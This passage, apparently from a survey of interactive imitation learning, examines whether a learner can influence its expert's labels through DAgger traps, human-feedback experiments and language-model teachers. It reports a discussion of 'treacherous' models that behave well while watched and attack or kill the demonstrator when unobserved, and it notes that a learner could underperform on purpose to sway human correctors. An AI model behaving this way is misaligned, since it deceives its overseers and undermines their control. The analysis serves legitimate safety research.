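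The worry about rare traps arose over a related method, Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent hands risky decisions to an advisor. One of the authors asked about a trap that the advisor falls into with probability 10⁻⁹, and whether anything limited the agent's own chance of falling in. Kosoy replied that nothing in her paper did, because it assumed an advisor who never takes an unsafe action. She said she could relax that assumption, but her agent would then need to know limits on the advisor's probabilities. Her agent aims to outperform its advisor, she explained, which takes stronger assumptions than imitation. The author answered that the imitator needs only a guess at the prior weight of the true demonstrator, regardless of how many traps there are or how likely each one is. The imitator's designer therefore has to know less, but a trap with probability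 10⁻⁹ is much too likely for the proven limit to be informative in the 100-step case above. When a commenter asked for a limit only slightly above the demonstrator's own probability, the author had not proved one, but was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof and not in the algorithm.

A longer exchange concerned the number of queries. One commenter imagined N equally likely models, only one of them honest, and N dangerous decisions, with false alarms coming from each of the other models in turn. The imitator would have to query at every decision, so the number of queries would grow in proportion to N. The author agreed that no better guarantee was possible in that case, but thought it unrealistic, because most wrong models would make different mistakes early and be ruled out quickly. The number of queries would then be proportional to the weight of treacherous models relative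 to the honest one, which the author found acceptable. The commenter objected that if the honest model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, the ratio could be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Neither could show what the ratio would be in practice.

Other commenters doubted that the result would carry over to neural networks. An ensemble of networks could replace the list of models, but networks trained in similar ways tend to share errors, and the imitator would not query if they all made the same mistake. The author accepted this and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. Another comment in effect questioned fairness by pointing out that "user takes action a" and "AI takes action a" are physically different events, and that a treacherous model might exploit the difference.

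In the objection closest to label influence, a thought experiment, the learner kills the demonstrator. Every treacherous model behaves perfectly while the demonstrator is watching and attacks when the demonstrator is distracted. The author replied that queries become rare but remain well timed. If the true model is still among those kept, it assigns zero probability to the killing action, so the imitator asks the demonstrator instead.

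The commenter then supposed 10¹⁰ equally weighted models and α = 10⁻⁴. The imitator would keep only 10⁴ of them, so the true one would have a one-in-a-million chance of being included, and the demonstrator would die. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the imitator would keep them all and the attack would fail. The theorem requires α to be smaller than the true model's weight, here 10⁻¹⁰, so α = 10⁻⁴ doesn't meet its conditions. But a designer has to guess that weight, and lowering α raises the limit on queries, which grows with the cube of 1/α.

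The same commenter noted that once the demonstrator is dead, every query returns "no action". The imitator drops the models that predict anything else and ends up imitating a demonstrator who does nothing. By the paper's definitions it has learned correctly, because a demonstrator's policy covers every possible history, including the one in which the imitator killed them. The demonstrator's policy stayed fixed, but the imitator still determined every later answer by killing them.

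## The case that choosing the states is enough to change what is learned

Even when every label is correct, the learner can end up with the wrong policy if the policy class, the set of policies that training can produce, contains none that agrees with the expert in every state. Some errors are then unavoidable, and training keeps the total low by leaving them in states that rarely come up. The learner's behavior determines how often each state comes up, so it also affects which errors remain.

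Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that this can permanently keep DAgger from learning the best policy in the class. In some tasks, behavior cloning is certain to reach that policy as demonstrations accumulate, while DAgger may settle on a worse one however many labels it collects (Theorem 5.1). If DAgger starts from m demonstrations, the probability of this failure is at least c × e^(−m), where c is a positive constant.

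### A tree with two policies

The proof uses a tree that the learner descends in three steps, going left or right at each. The expert answers "left" at the top and throughout the left branch, and "right" throughout the right branch. The policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". A learner that chooses left at the top slips to the right branch with probability μ = 1/4. All other moves go in the chosen direction.

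The expected number of disagreements with the expert in one run is

- for "always left": 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2 = 2μ = 0.5
- for "always right": 1, because it is wrong at the top and correct in the two steps after that.

"Always left" is therefore the better policy. Neither policy depends on the state, so training picks whichever label is more common in the data. A demonstration without a slip is labeled left, left, left, and one with a slip is labeled left, right, right. Demonstrations average 2.5 left labels and 0.5 right labels, so cloning finds the better policy with enough demonstrations.

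DAgger starts from the same demonstrations but then adds labels from the learner's own runs. Suppose "right" has the majority at the start. The learner goes right at the top, and the expert labels the three states left, right, right. All three labels are correct, including the "left" that corrects the learner's mistake, but they add two votes for "right" and one for "left", so the majority for "right" grows by one. Each later run does the same, so the learner never changes its policy.

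If k of the m demonstrations slipped, "right" has 2k votes and "left" has 3m − 2k, so "right" starts with the majority when k is more than three quarters of m.

| Demonstrations (m) | Slips needed | Chance of starting in the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4 or more | 1.6% |
| 20 | 16 or more | 0.00004% |

The chance rises at m = 5 because four slips are again enough, and one demonstration can now be free of slips. A learner that starts with "left" can also fall into the trap later, since its own runs slip a quarter of the time. With one demonstration and one run per round, this only raises the total risk from 25% to about 25.3%. Twenty demonstrations make the trap negligible in this tree, so the theorem shows that such a failure is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

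### Why the DAgger guarantee still holds

DAgger's guarantee compares the learner with the best single policy on the states the learner visited. In the trap, nearly all the data come from runs labeled left, right, right. "Always right" disagrees with a third of those labels and "always left" with two thirds, so DAgger returns "always right", the best policy for its data, with essentially zero regret. The 2011 bound also holds. With disagreements as the cost, u = 1, T = 3 and ε = 1/3, so the bound allows an extra cost of 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is what "always right" incurs. Validation doesn't help, because every policy trained after the demonstrations is "always right".

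Laskey and colleagues give a more familiar example of low regret with a bad result. A racing car reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one, and a poor initial policy takes the muddy one. The expert disagrees with the learner at the fork but agrees with its steering from then on, because the car can no longer avoid the mud. Suppose the fork comes at the start of a 100-step race and the mud adds 0.4 to the cost of every step. One wrong choice in 100 gives ε = 0.01, which looks excellent. But even if the expert took over after the wrong turn, the mud would add 0.4 × 100 = 40 to the total cost, so u is 40 and the bound allows an extra cost of 40 × 100 × 0.01 = 40.

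The fork alone does not trap the learner permanently. The expert labels it "take the paved road" on every lap, and a policy that can recognize the fork could learn this without changing how it steers on mud. The learner stays on the muddy road only if correcting its choice at the fork would lose more agreement with the expert elsewhere than it would gain at the fork, as in the tree.

A stricter measure, dynamic regret, compares each round's policy with the best policy for that round's states. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) uses it to study DAgger when the states depend on the policy. The paper proves convergence if the distribution of trajectories changes slowly enough as the policy changes. Its algorithm adjusts the strength of regularization, a penalty used in training, to meet the conditions for convergence.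 In simulated balancing and walking tasks, the algorithm reduced dynamic regret and made the policy less prone to jump back and forth between rounds.

But a learner can converge to the wrong policy. In the tree, "always right" makes one mistake on the states it visits, where "always left" would make two. "Always left" is likewise the best policy on the states it visits. Both policies therefore have zero dynamic regret, and both are resting points, meaning that each best fits the data it produces. The biased-coin example had only one such point, which repeated refitting reached. In the tree, a few early runs can decide which of the two resting points the learner reaches.

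### A robot that strays into the wrong region

A simulation by Laskey and colleagues shows the same conflict in a control task. A robot, modeled as a point mass, starts at (−15, −10) and has 35 steps to reach a target at (0, 0) by applying forces in two directions. Its mass is 1 in the region that contains the start and the target, and 4 in a region beyond the target, where both coordinates exceed 12. The same force changes its velocity only a quarter as much there, so the expert uses a different linear rule in each region.

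The learner is limited to a single linear rule, fitted by least squares. The expert's demonstrations stay in the first region, where one linear rule is enough, and cloning converged to the expert's performance. Under DAgger, the learner strayed into the second region and collected correct labels that followed a different rule. Training then had to fit one rule to both sets of labels. DAgger's average performance over 200 trials did not reach the expert's.

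These labels do harm because DAgger gives every example in its pooled data equal weight, even if the current policy is unlikely to visit that state again. Some labels show how to recover from mistakes that a better policy would not make. In the Mario game, the player learned from such labels to free itself from an obstacle. Here they make the robot worse at the part of the task that matters, because the learner cannot represent both the recovery and the behavior that part requires.

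### Richer policies and expert control

The most direct reply is to give the learner a richer policy class. If the learner in the tree can give a different answer in each state, a run down the right branch teaches it to go left at the top and right on that branch, as the expert does. On the next run it will probably reach the left branch and learn the rest. The robot's conflict also disappears if it can use a separate rule in each region.

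Laskey and colleagues tested the effect of richer policies in 100 randomly generated 15-by-15 grid worlds. The learner earned 10 points at a goal and lost 10 on penalty squares, which made up 15% of the grid. At each step, it had a 16% chance of moving to an unintended neighboring square. The expert was a program that computed the optimal policy, and DAgger began with one demonstration. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, which could represent the expert's policy, cloning and DAgger improved at the same rate and both matched the expert. This also held when the experimenters replaced 30% of the labels with random ones, although both methods then needed more data.

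With a linear classifier too simple to represent the expert's policy, DAgger did better than cloning. The policy class was also too small in the tree and the two-region task, but there cloning did better. A limited policy class makes the trap possible, but in these randomly generated grid worlds, training on the learner's own states helped more than it hurt on average. The grid worlds also used a program as the expert. The same paper's study with people labeling a real robot's runs, which the next section covers, was less favorable to DAgger.

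Letting the expert take some of the steps is a less reliable fix. Suppose every state on the left branch has the label "left", every state on the right branch has the label "right", and the expert takes each step with probability β. A learner with the policy "always right" now reaches the left branch with probability 0.75β. A run that does so gives "left" a net gain of three votes, and any other run gives "right" a net gain of one. In expectation, "left" therefore gains 3 × 0.75β − (1 − 0.75β) = 3β − 1 votes on "right" per run. If β stays above 1/3, "left" eventually wins.

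DAgger's theory, however, requires the average of β to fall to zero. Suppose the only demonstration slipped, each round consists of one run, and β starts at 1/2 and halves after each round. The learner then escapes only about half the time, because the expert's help fades while the majority for "right" grows. Laskey and colleagues remark that a result similar to their theorem holds with this kind of mixing.

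### When interaction beats cloning

Later theory mostly assumes that the policy class contains the expert. At least one policy then fits all the labels, whatever states come up, so a learner with low regret can't keep getting a third of them wrong. Under this assumption, the learner's choice of states mainly affects how fast it learns.

Li and Zhang start from the finding that interaction gives no general advantage per labeled trajectory, which rests on this assumption. The finding comes from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which analyzes cloning with the logarithmic loss. This loss is log(1/p) when the policy gave probability p to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, n demonstrations and a class of N policies, the cloned policy's shortfall in reward is at most proportional to R × log(N)/n, where R is the largest total reward in an episode.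 The corresponding bound for DAgger is proportional to uT × log(N)/n. If each step yields a reward between 0 and 1, R is at most T, so cloning's bound is no worse when u is about 1 or more.

The paper also gives a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where u is only 1 and no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times T/n. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average stayed the same, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow significantly with task length.

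Under these bounds, interaction can still help in particular cases. The bounds favor cloning when one set of parameters serves every time step, as in most practical systems. If each step has its own separate policy, DAgger's bound can improve on cloning's by replacing R with u. Interaction can also help when the expert's behavior is hard to copy but mistakes in copying it are easy to repair. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern. Cloning has to learn this pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn to correct it at the second, so the number of episodes DAgger needs does not grow with the pattern's complexity.

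Another of their examples adds a "revealing" state, where the expert's answer shows which of two candidate policies the expert is following. The expert never goes there, so demonstrations never include it. DAgger doesn't exploit it either, because it doesn't deliberately explore. A learner designed to visit the state can identify the expert's policy after a few episodes. In this example, choosing the states makes learning much faster, and every label is still correct. Whether ordinary training would reward a learner for seeking out such states is discussed later.

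A poor choice of states can also make learning very slow. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a car on the edge of a cliff. Any wrong action there sends the car off the cliff for the rest of the episode. The expert usually stays on the edge and sometimes moves to a safe slope, from which it can return. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that doesn't know how to leave gets stuck.

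Cloning gets no data from the rest area because the expert never makes the mistake that leads to it. A purely interactive learner's early policies soon drive off the cliff, so they reach few of the edge states it needs to learn about. Li and Zhang call this a cold start and combine the two kinds of data to avoid it. The learner first learns from demonstrations to stay on the edge, then from a few queries to leave the rest area. They prove that in a version of this task, the combined method can match the expert, while either source alone falls far short even with far more labels.

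Another simulated version had 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope. Cloning still performed poorly after it had seen 80% of the slope, because the rest area remained unlabeled. The interactive learner explored the edge slowly. Starting the combined learner with 800 labeled states from demonstrations made learning much more efficient, but with only 200 it still had to explore the edge first. Enough labels will eventually overcome this cold start, but not the trap in the tree.

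None of these positive results applies to Laskey and colleagues' theorem, because neither "always left" nor "always right" is the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues note that if even the best available policy makes some errors on the expert's states, the harm from those errors can grow with the length of the task. They leave open how interactive and offline methods compare in this setting.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) summarizes later work. One line of research found that errors grow again when the policy class does not contain the expert. Under further conditions, the interactive algorithm GUITAR gives guarantees in this setting by starting runs from states the expert visits. In the tree, the learner would then keep getting labels from the left branch even while it preferred to go right. Another study considered demonstrations in which some actions come from a different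 policy. Offline methods that learn a policy directly needed exponentially many samples, while the interactive method NAIL avoided this by also querying the expert.

### Questions that people cannot answer reliably

So far, the expert has had a correct answer for every state the learner reached, but a learner that chooses its own questions may ask some that have no clear answer. Researchers encountered this problem long before DAgger in work on membership queries, where a learner constructs an input and asks which class it belongs to. In one test, Baum and Lang used a randomly generated neural network as the expert, which could classify any input exactly. Learning from queries worked in that test, on problems where 150 hours of conventional training had fitted only 90% of the training data.

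Lang and Baum then tried a method of this kind on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries, and reported in 1992 that it had failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe what went wrong. The algorithm searched for the boundary between classes, so a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and people gave very inconsistent answers. Studies in cognitive psychology had found that such inconsistency is normal when people have to say exactly where a concept ends.

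This is still state selection, provided the learner's behavior does not influence the answers. But the learner has used a query on a digit whose label is nearly random, when a clearer digit would have produced a reliable label. Asking again and taking the majority would not help much, because the votes are nearly even.

Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the expert answer "I don't know". In one version of their model, the final classifier may give those inputs any label, since a person could not be sure of them either. This is harder to apply to a robot or a car, which must act in every state it reaches. DAgger's queries are less artificial because its states come from running a policy in the environment, not from blending two images. But a poor policy can still reach states in which an expert has never had to act.

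Ambiguous states may also let the learner influence the labels. A person who sees a clear "5" will probably label it "5" even if the screen suggests "7", but the same suggestion could easily decide their answer when the digit is blurred. If so, a learner that reaches more ambiguous states also reaches more states where its own behavior can change the expert's label.

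## The case that labels follow the learner: human experts

People who teach a machine respond to its recent behavior as well as to the situation in front of them. On the third view, a learner that changes its behavior therefore also changes the answers it gets. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue against a common assumption in robot learning that a trainer's feedback depends only on the behavior the trainer wants to teach. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, describe feedback as a judgment of the learner's recent behavior relative to the policy the trainer has in mind. Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, reject the idea that knowledge passes only from tutor to robot. In their user study, the robot learner's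 feedback changed the movements people demonstrated to it. They argue that such feedback strongly shapes how tutors signal what matters in an action.

Evidence for this view has to show that the average label changes with the learner's behavior. Human labels can also vary because a person is inconsistent, which scatters the labels around the same average, or because of something the learner doesn't control, such as the design of a joystick.

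### Rating a virtual dog

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The experimenters told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, which was marked with punishments (scolding, a mild electric shock) and rewards (praise, treats).

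The experimenters had programmed all the dog's moves, so it did not learn anything. In the first two runs it took a bad, alright or good route, depending on the participant's group. In the third run every dog took the alright route, so all three groups rated the same first step from the same square.

| Dog's behavior in the first two runs | Mean rating of the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
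|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The "bad" group's ratings differed significantly from those of each of the other groups, while the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly from each other. The 28-point gap between "bad" and "alright" is large, about 1.2 standard deviations. A learner could cause this systematic shift by behaving badly first. Some of the shift may come from what the experimenters said about the dog, though, and a real learner can make an impression only through its behavior.

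Participants rated how good a step was, whereas DAgger's expert names the right step. The best route was the same for all three dogs, so participants could have named the same first step in every group and still rated the dog's step differently. The experiment doesn't show whether their action labels would have differed between groups.

### Why the dependence can be good teaching

MacGlashan and colleagues consider this dependence useful and describe three teaching strategies that rely on it. Trainers can reduce their praise as the learner picks up a good habit, which saves effort. They can give stronger feedback for bigger improvements, which helps the learner identify what matters most. And they can praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, then criticize it once the learner can do better.

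The advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, behaves in all these ways. It is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the learner takes action a and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected reward if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. For a learner that always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5. For a learner that always takes the best, the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. The advantage of the best action also shrinks as the learner chooses it more often. If the learner chooses it half the time and the worst action otherwise, its advantage is 10 − 5 = 5, but at 90% it is 10 − 9 = 1, and at 100% it is zero.

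The dog ratings fit this formula only loosely. When an alright dog repeats its usual step, the step's advantage is zero, but participants rated it −18.3 on average. The experiment is stronger evidence that ratings depend on the learner's policy than it is for any exact rule relating the two.

Their algorithm, COACH, uses human feedback as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They used it to train five behaviors on a small wheeled robot. Arumugam and colleagues extended it to a neural network that learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. An older method, TAMER, fits a fixed model of the feedback for each state and action. If a trainer stops praising a behavior because the robot has mastered it, TAMER can unlearn the behavior.

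DAgger would have a similar problem if its experts gave ratings of this kind, because it pools the answers from all rounds. A step rated 9.8 after bad behavior and −18.3 after alright behavior would average about −4 in the pooled data, which neither group of trainers meant. COACH avoids this by applying each rating to the policy the trainer was watching, or one close to it. Action labels should be safer to pool, since "steer left" is meant to be correct regardless of who was driving.

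### Correcting a good or a bad robot

A physical robot's track record can also affect when people step in. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 participants supervise a robot arm as it put colored shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm toward the right hole when they thought it necessary. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan that would have succeeded in 25% of the 64 trials for half the participants and in 75% for the others.

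Wang and colleagues report that people overlooked more of the less competent robot's mistakes. They had expected the opposite, that people would trust the more competent robot and so overlook its mistakes. Participants failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's planned failures, compared with 2.8% of the more competent robot's. They made unnecessary corrections in 2.0% of the less competent robot's planned successes, compared with 9.8% of the more competent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the more competent robot to a higher standard and gave the less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

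However, the published figures are inconsistent. Three quarters of the less competent robot's trials were planned failures. If participants had missed 11.3% of these, about a quarter of the trials they didn't correct would have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. The rates also imply about 1,290 corrections of that robot, while the paper reports 1,411. Swapping the two missed-correction rates would raise the expected count to about 1,409. The study still suggests that competence changes people's readiness to correct a robot, but the direction of the effect on missed corrections is doubtful.

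A learner could control this shift, since a real robot's record depends on its policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider having a robot make occasional, harmless mistakes on purpose to discourage needless corrections. But the study measured whether and when people stepped in, and the correct hole for each shape never changed, so it provides little evidence on whether a learner's record would lead people to choose a different action.

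Some systems treat an expert's not intervening as a label. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) propose a method that counts the learner's actions as good enough for as long as the expert doesn't take over. If a learner's track record makes the expert slower to step in, the same action in the same state can count as approved in one session and as a mistake in another. In DAgger's usual form, the expert labels every state, so this hesitation cannot remove a label.

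### Labeling a drone from the ground

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a small quadrotor to fly between trees using one camera. Their study shows what labeling every state is like for a person. After the first demonstrations, the pilot gave labels with a joystick that had no effect on the flight.

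This caused two kinds of error. Pilots could easily tell whether the drone should go left or right, but they often steered too far because they couldn't see it respond to the joystick. They also labeled late because they had to react to what the drone did and could not plan their own flight. Performance could degrade quickly once the learner started to copy these commands. To reduce the overshooting, Ross and colleagues added a line to the camera image showing roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone. To reduce the delay, they let pilots label a recording played at a third of its real speed.

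The excessive turning was systematic, but Ross and colleagues attribute it to the missing feedback, which the experimenters control. The delay depends partly on the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual lag in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. If the pilots' lag was similar, then at about ten commands per second, two to eight images after a sudden swerve would be labeled with a command meant for an earlier view. At a third of the speed, the same lag covers at most three images. A learner that reached the same views smoothly would get better labels, because the pilot could anticipate them. The learner can therefore influence its labels accidentally, through its recent motion. The drone's policy received a smoothed history of its own past commands as input, so it could partly distinguish sudden approaches from smooth ones.

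The interface could also have influenced the labels by showing the learner's command as a white line next to a red line for the pilot's. In the example frame that Ross and colleagues print, the white line points at a tree and the red line points safely to the right, so the pilot was not simply copying the learner. Finding out whether the white line drew the pilots' commands toward the learner's would require comparing labels given with and without it.

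Despite these difficulties, the labels were good enough to train on. After three rounds in an indoor test, the pilot no longer had to intervene. Outdoors, the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometers.

### A robot trained by ten students

Laskey and colleagues directly compared the two ways of collecting labels. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the robot with a game controller. Each then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labeled 40 of the robot's own runs in two rounds of 20, as in DAgger. Half the students did the labeling first. To label a run, the students watched it at half speed and used a mouse to show what the robot should have done, while an overlay displayed the size of the movement they had chosen.

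Laskey and colleagues tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on retroactive labels about 40%. The gap was statistically significant, but it has at least two possible causes. One is state selection, related to the trap in the tree: the robot's own runs included awkward positions from which it had to back up or change direction quickly, and these are harder to learn. Another is that the students' labels may have been worse.

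To examine the labels, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to steer the robot through five more runs each. The students then labeled recordings of these runs, trying to reproduce the controls they had just used. The correlation between their labels and their own controls was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. Squared, these correlations mean that the original controls account for about 36% of the variation in the rotation labels and about 5% of the variation in the arm extension labels.

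The students were labeling their own runs, with no learner to influence them, so this result shows inconsistency rather than steering. It also shows how poorly retroactive labels can reproduce what a person would do while in control. It doesn't establish whether the errors were random, because a correlation isn't affected by a constant bias or by a habit of making every movement too large, as the drone pilots did.

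Random errors alone would not obviously put DAgger at a disadvantage. In the same paper's grid worlds, random labels slowed cloning and DAgger about equally. But both methods received the same kind of bad labels there, whereas the students had a live robot to respond to in one condition and only a video in the other.

Spencer and colleagues studied how an inconsistent expert affects a learner in a simulated car race. The expert was a neural network that scored the learner's actions and took over when a score was poor. It often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it let some bad moves pass and interrupted some good ones. Two methods that learn from such interventions improved fastest at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human would have a similar effect. But their expert's scoring rule was fixed in advance, so its inconsistency was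 not a response to the learner's history. They also say that labeling without control leads to delay and overcorrection, but they cite the drone study for this, so it is not separate evidence.

### Seeing a suggestion first

A learner's proposed action can affect a label even if its past behavior doesn't. Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean staying too close to a first suggestion. The most relevant experiments come from intensive care, where the label is an action, such as giving a patient a certain amount of fluid or of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

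In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors read descriptions of patients and prescribed doses. The same patients appeared with no extra information, with information from other doctors, with a dose suggested by an AI system, or with that dose and an explanation.

| Information shown | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
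|---|---|---|
| From other doctors | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

All four changes in the two AI rows were statistically significant. The patient is the same in every row, so the shift comes from the display. But these are absolute changes, which count increases and decreases in dose alike, so ordinary variation between doctors produces a figure above zero, as the 70 ml in the top row suggests. The AI's contribution is therefore probably much smaller than 90 ml.

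*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a simulated ward and recorded each doctor's dose before revealing the AI's. After the reveal, doctors changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46%. Some might have done so after a second look even without seeing the AI's dose. Doctors' initial doses for the same patient also varied widely, so a small set of labels from a few doctors would vary widely even if nobody had seen a suggestion.

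Text annotation gives similar results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of five people labeled quotations with help from a GPT language model. When at least three of the five had to agree on a label, the group's labels overlapped with the model's suggestions by 81% to 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. High overlap alone is weak evidence of influence, since good suggestions would also match careful human labels. But all five people were significantly more likely to agree when the model's labels were already highlighted on the screen, which suggests that the way a suggestion appears affects how readily people accept it.

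Agreement between annotators is then a poor check on quality. If five people lean toward the same suggestion, they will agree more, including on its mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found errors were more systematic when people reviewed ready-made labels and more random when they labeled from scratch.

### When a poor record made no difference

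The same paper contains the most careful test of whether a suggester's recent accuracy changes people's labels. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The experimenters had actually written all the figures. The first three were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then judged the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

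The early record did not meaningfully affect how accurately workers judged the seven figures, how many they rejected, or what kinds of mistakes they made. Beck and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that it would. With so many participants, the study was unlikely to miss a large effect.

This result limits how far the dog experiment can be generalized. People rate behavior partly by comparing it with earlier behavior, so it is reasonable for ratings to change when that behavior does. Whether a number matches a table is a question of fact, which a worker can check without thinking about the previous three tables. Many action labels probably fall between these cases. An expert can check whether the car is about to hit a wall, but judging how hard to brake behind a truck depends more on impressions. Three tables are also a short history compared with hours of watching a learner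 drive.

Other factors in the experiment did matter. Workers who had to type in the correct value after rejecting a figure rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. Workers with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than skeptical ones did. Workers also missed more of the harder errors, catching 82% of figures with a spelling-type error, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what to count. This last result fits the idea that people rely on suggestions more in unclear cases, but the rule may simply have been hard to apply, since every worker saw a suggestion and there was no group without one to compare.

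### Order and drift

A label can also depend on when in a session the question comes up. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two annotators labeled passages in random order, and 80 passages came up a second time without warning. One annotator changed the label on 19 of them (24%) and the other on 13 (16%), with no learner involved.

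For papers from 2026, the second annotator's use of the label "annoying" also jumped from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate stayed flat within each batch, and the annotator labeled the two batches on different days. This looks like a systematic shift that no learner controlled. Random order spreads such a shift evenly over the kinds of passage being compared. But in DAgger, each round brings a new policy and usually a new labeling session, so a shift between sessions would look the same as an effect of the new policy.

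*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) comes closer to the case where the learner chooses its own questions. In its user study, 26 people taught a robot, guided by an algorithm that asks for demonstrations. They later taught a related task on which they had not been guided before. The measure of their teaching was the success rate of the policy trained on these later demonstrations. This measures whether guidance makes people better teachers, a lasting change in the expert, but doesn't isolate how one question affects the answer to the next.

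### Which contexts a learner can set

Of everything the expert sees, the learner has most control over its own action, because its policy outputs that action. Hiding the command on the screen may not be enough, since an expert watching a video of the run will see its effects a moment later. The intensive-care experiments show that a displayed action can shift an expert's choice for the same patient. To steer a label toward a particular action this way, a learner would have to propose that action itself.

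The learner can also control its recent competence, at least in one direction, because it can always perform worse than it is able to. The evidence that this affects human judgment is mixed, since a poor record changed people's ratings and probably their willingness to step in, but not their factual judgments. When the expert labels a run live or from a continuous recording, the learner's actions also determine the order in which the expert sees the states. Shuffling the states after the run removes that control. No study described here shows how much order matters for action labels.

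A learner can't affect its experts' skill, their attitudes toward machines, the day on which they work, their pay, the playback speed or the effort needed to enter a correction. Experts' tiredness depends partly on how well they slept and partly on the learner, because a bad learner makes more work for them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people corrected the less competent robot about 47 times each and the more competent one about 18 times.

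No published study appears to have measured whether people give different action labels for the same state after different learner histories. MacGlashan and colleagues varied the history and kept the state fixed, but collected ratings rather than action labels. Beck and colleagues also varied the history, but asked about facts in a table. The intensive-care studies collected doctors' actions for fixed patients, but varied what the doctors saw on the screen, not the AI's earlier behavior. A later section proposes an experiment that combines these features. It would have to find differences larger than those that occur when people answer the same question twice.

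## Model teachers that read the learner's own text

When a person labels a drive, the road and the learner's record are separate, so an experimenter can hold one fixed and vary the other. That isn't possible when one language model scores another's writing, because the student's text so far, called the prefix, is part of the state. The teacher's probabilities for the next token depend on the prefix, so the student's words both select the state and influence the teacher's answer.

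Language models provide the clearest available test of whether a learner can influence its labels. Researchers can give a frozen teacher the same prefix repeatedly, or change the prefix while keeping the problem the same. Because the teacher itself is fixed, any change in its probabilities must come from the text.

Strictly speaking, a student has no label influence over such a teacher, which is a fixed function of the problem and the prefix. But the teacher's judgment of the underlying problem can still move. To see this, take the problem x alone as the state and the prefix y as the context. The earlier formula for the average label then becomes

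- average answer to x = Σ_y d(y | x) E(a | x, y)

Here d(y | x) is how often the student writes prefix y, and E(a | x, y) is the probability that the teacher, continuing from y, ends with answer a. Suppose the teacher reaches the correct answer 90% of the time from a sound prefix and 50% of the time from a flawed one. If 20% of the student's prefixes are flawed, the teacher is correct 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. If 60% are flawed, the same teacher is correct 66% of the time on the same problem.

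How to describe the learner's prefix depends on what the labels are for. The prefix is part of the state if the labels are meant to record how the teacher would continue this exact text, but if they are meant to teach the learner to solve the problem, the prefix is also context, and an error in it can make the labels worse.

### Finishing the student's work

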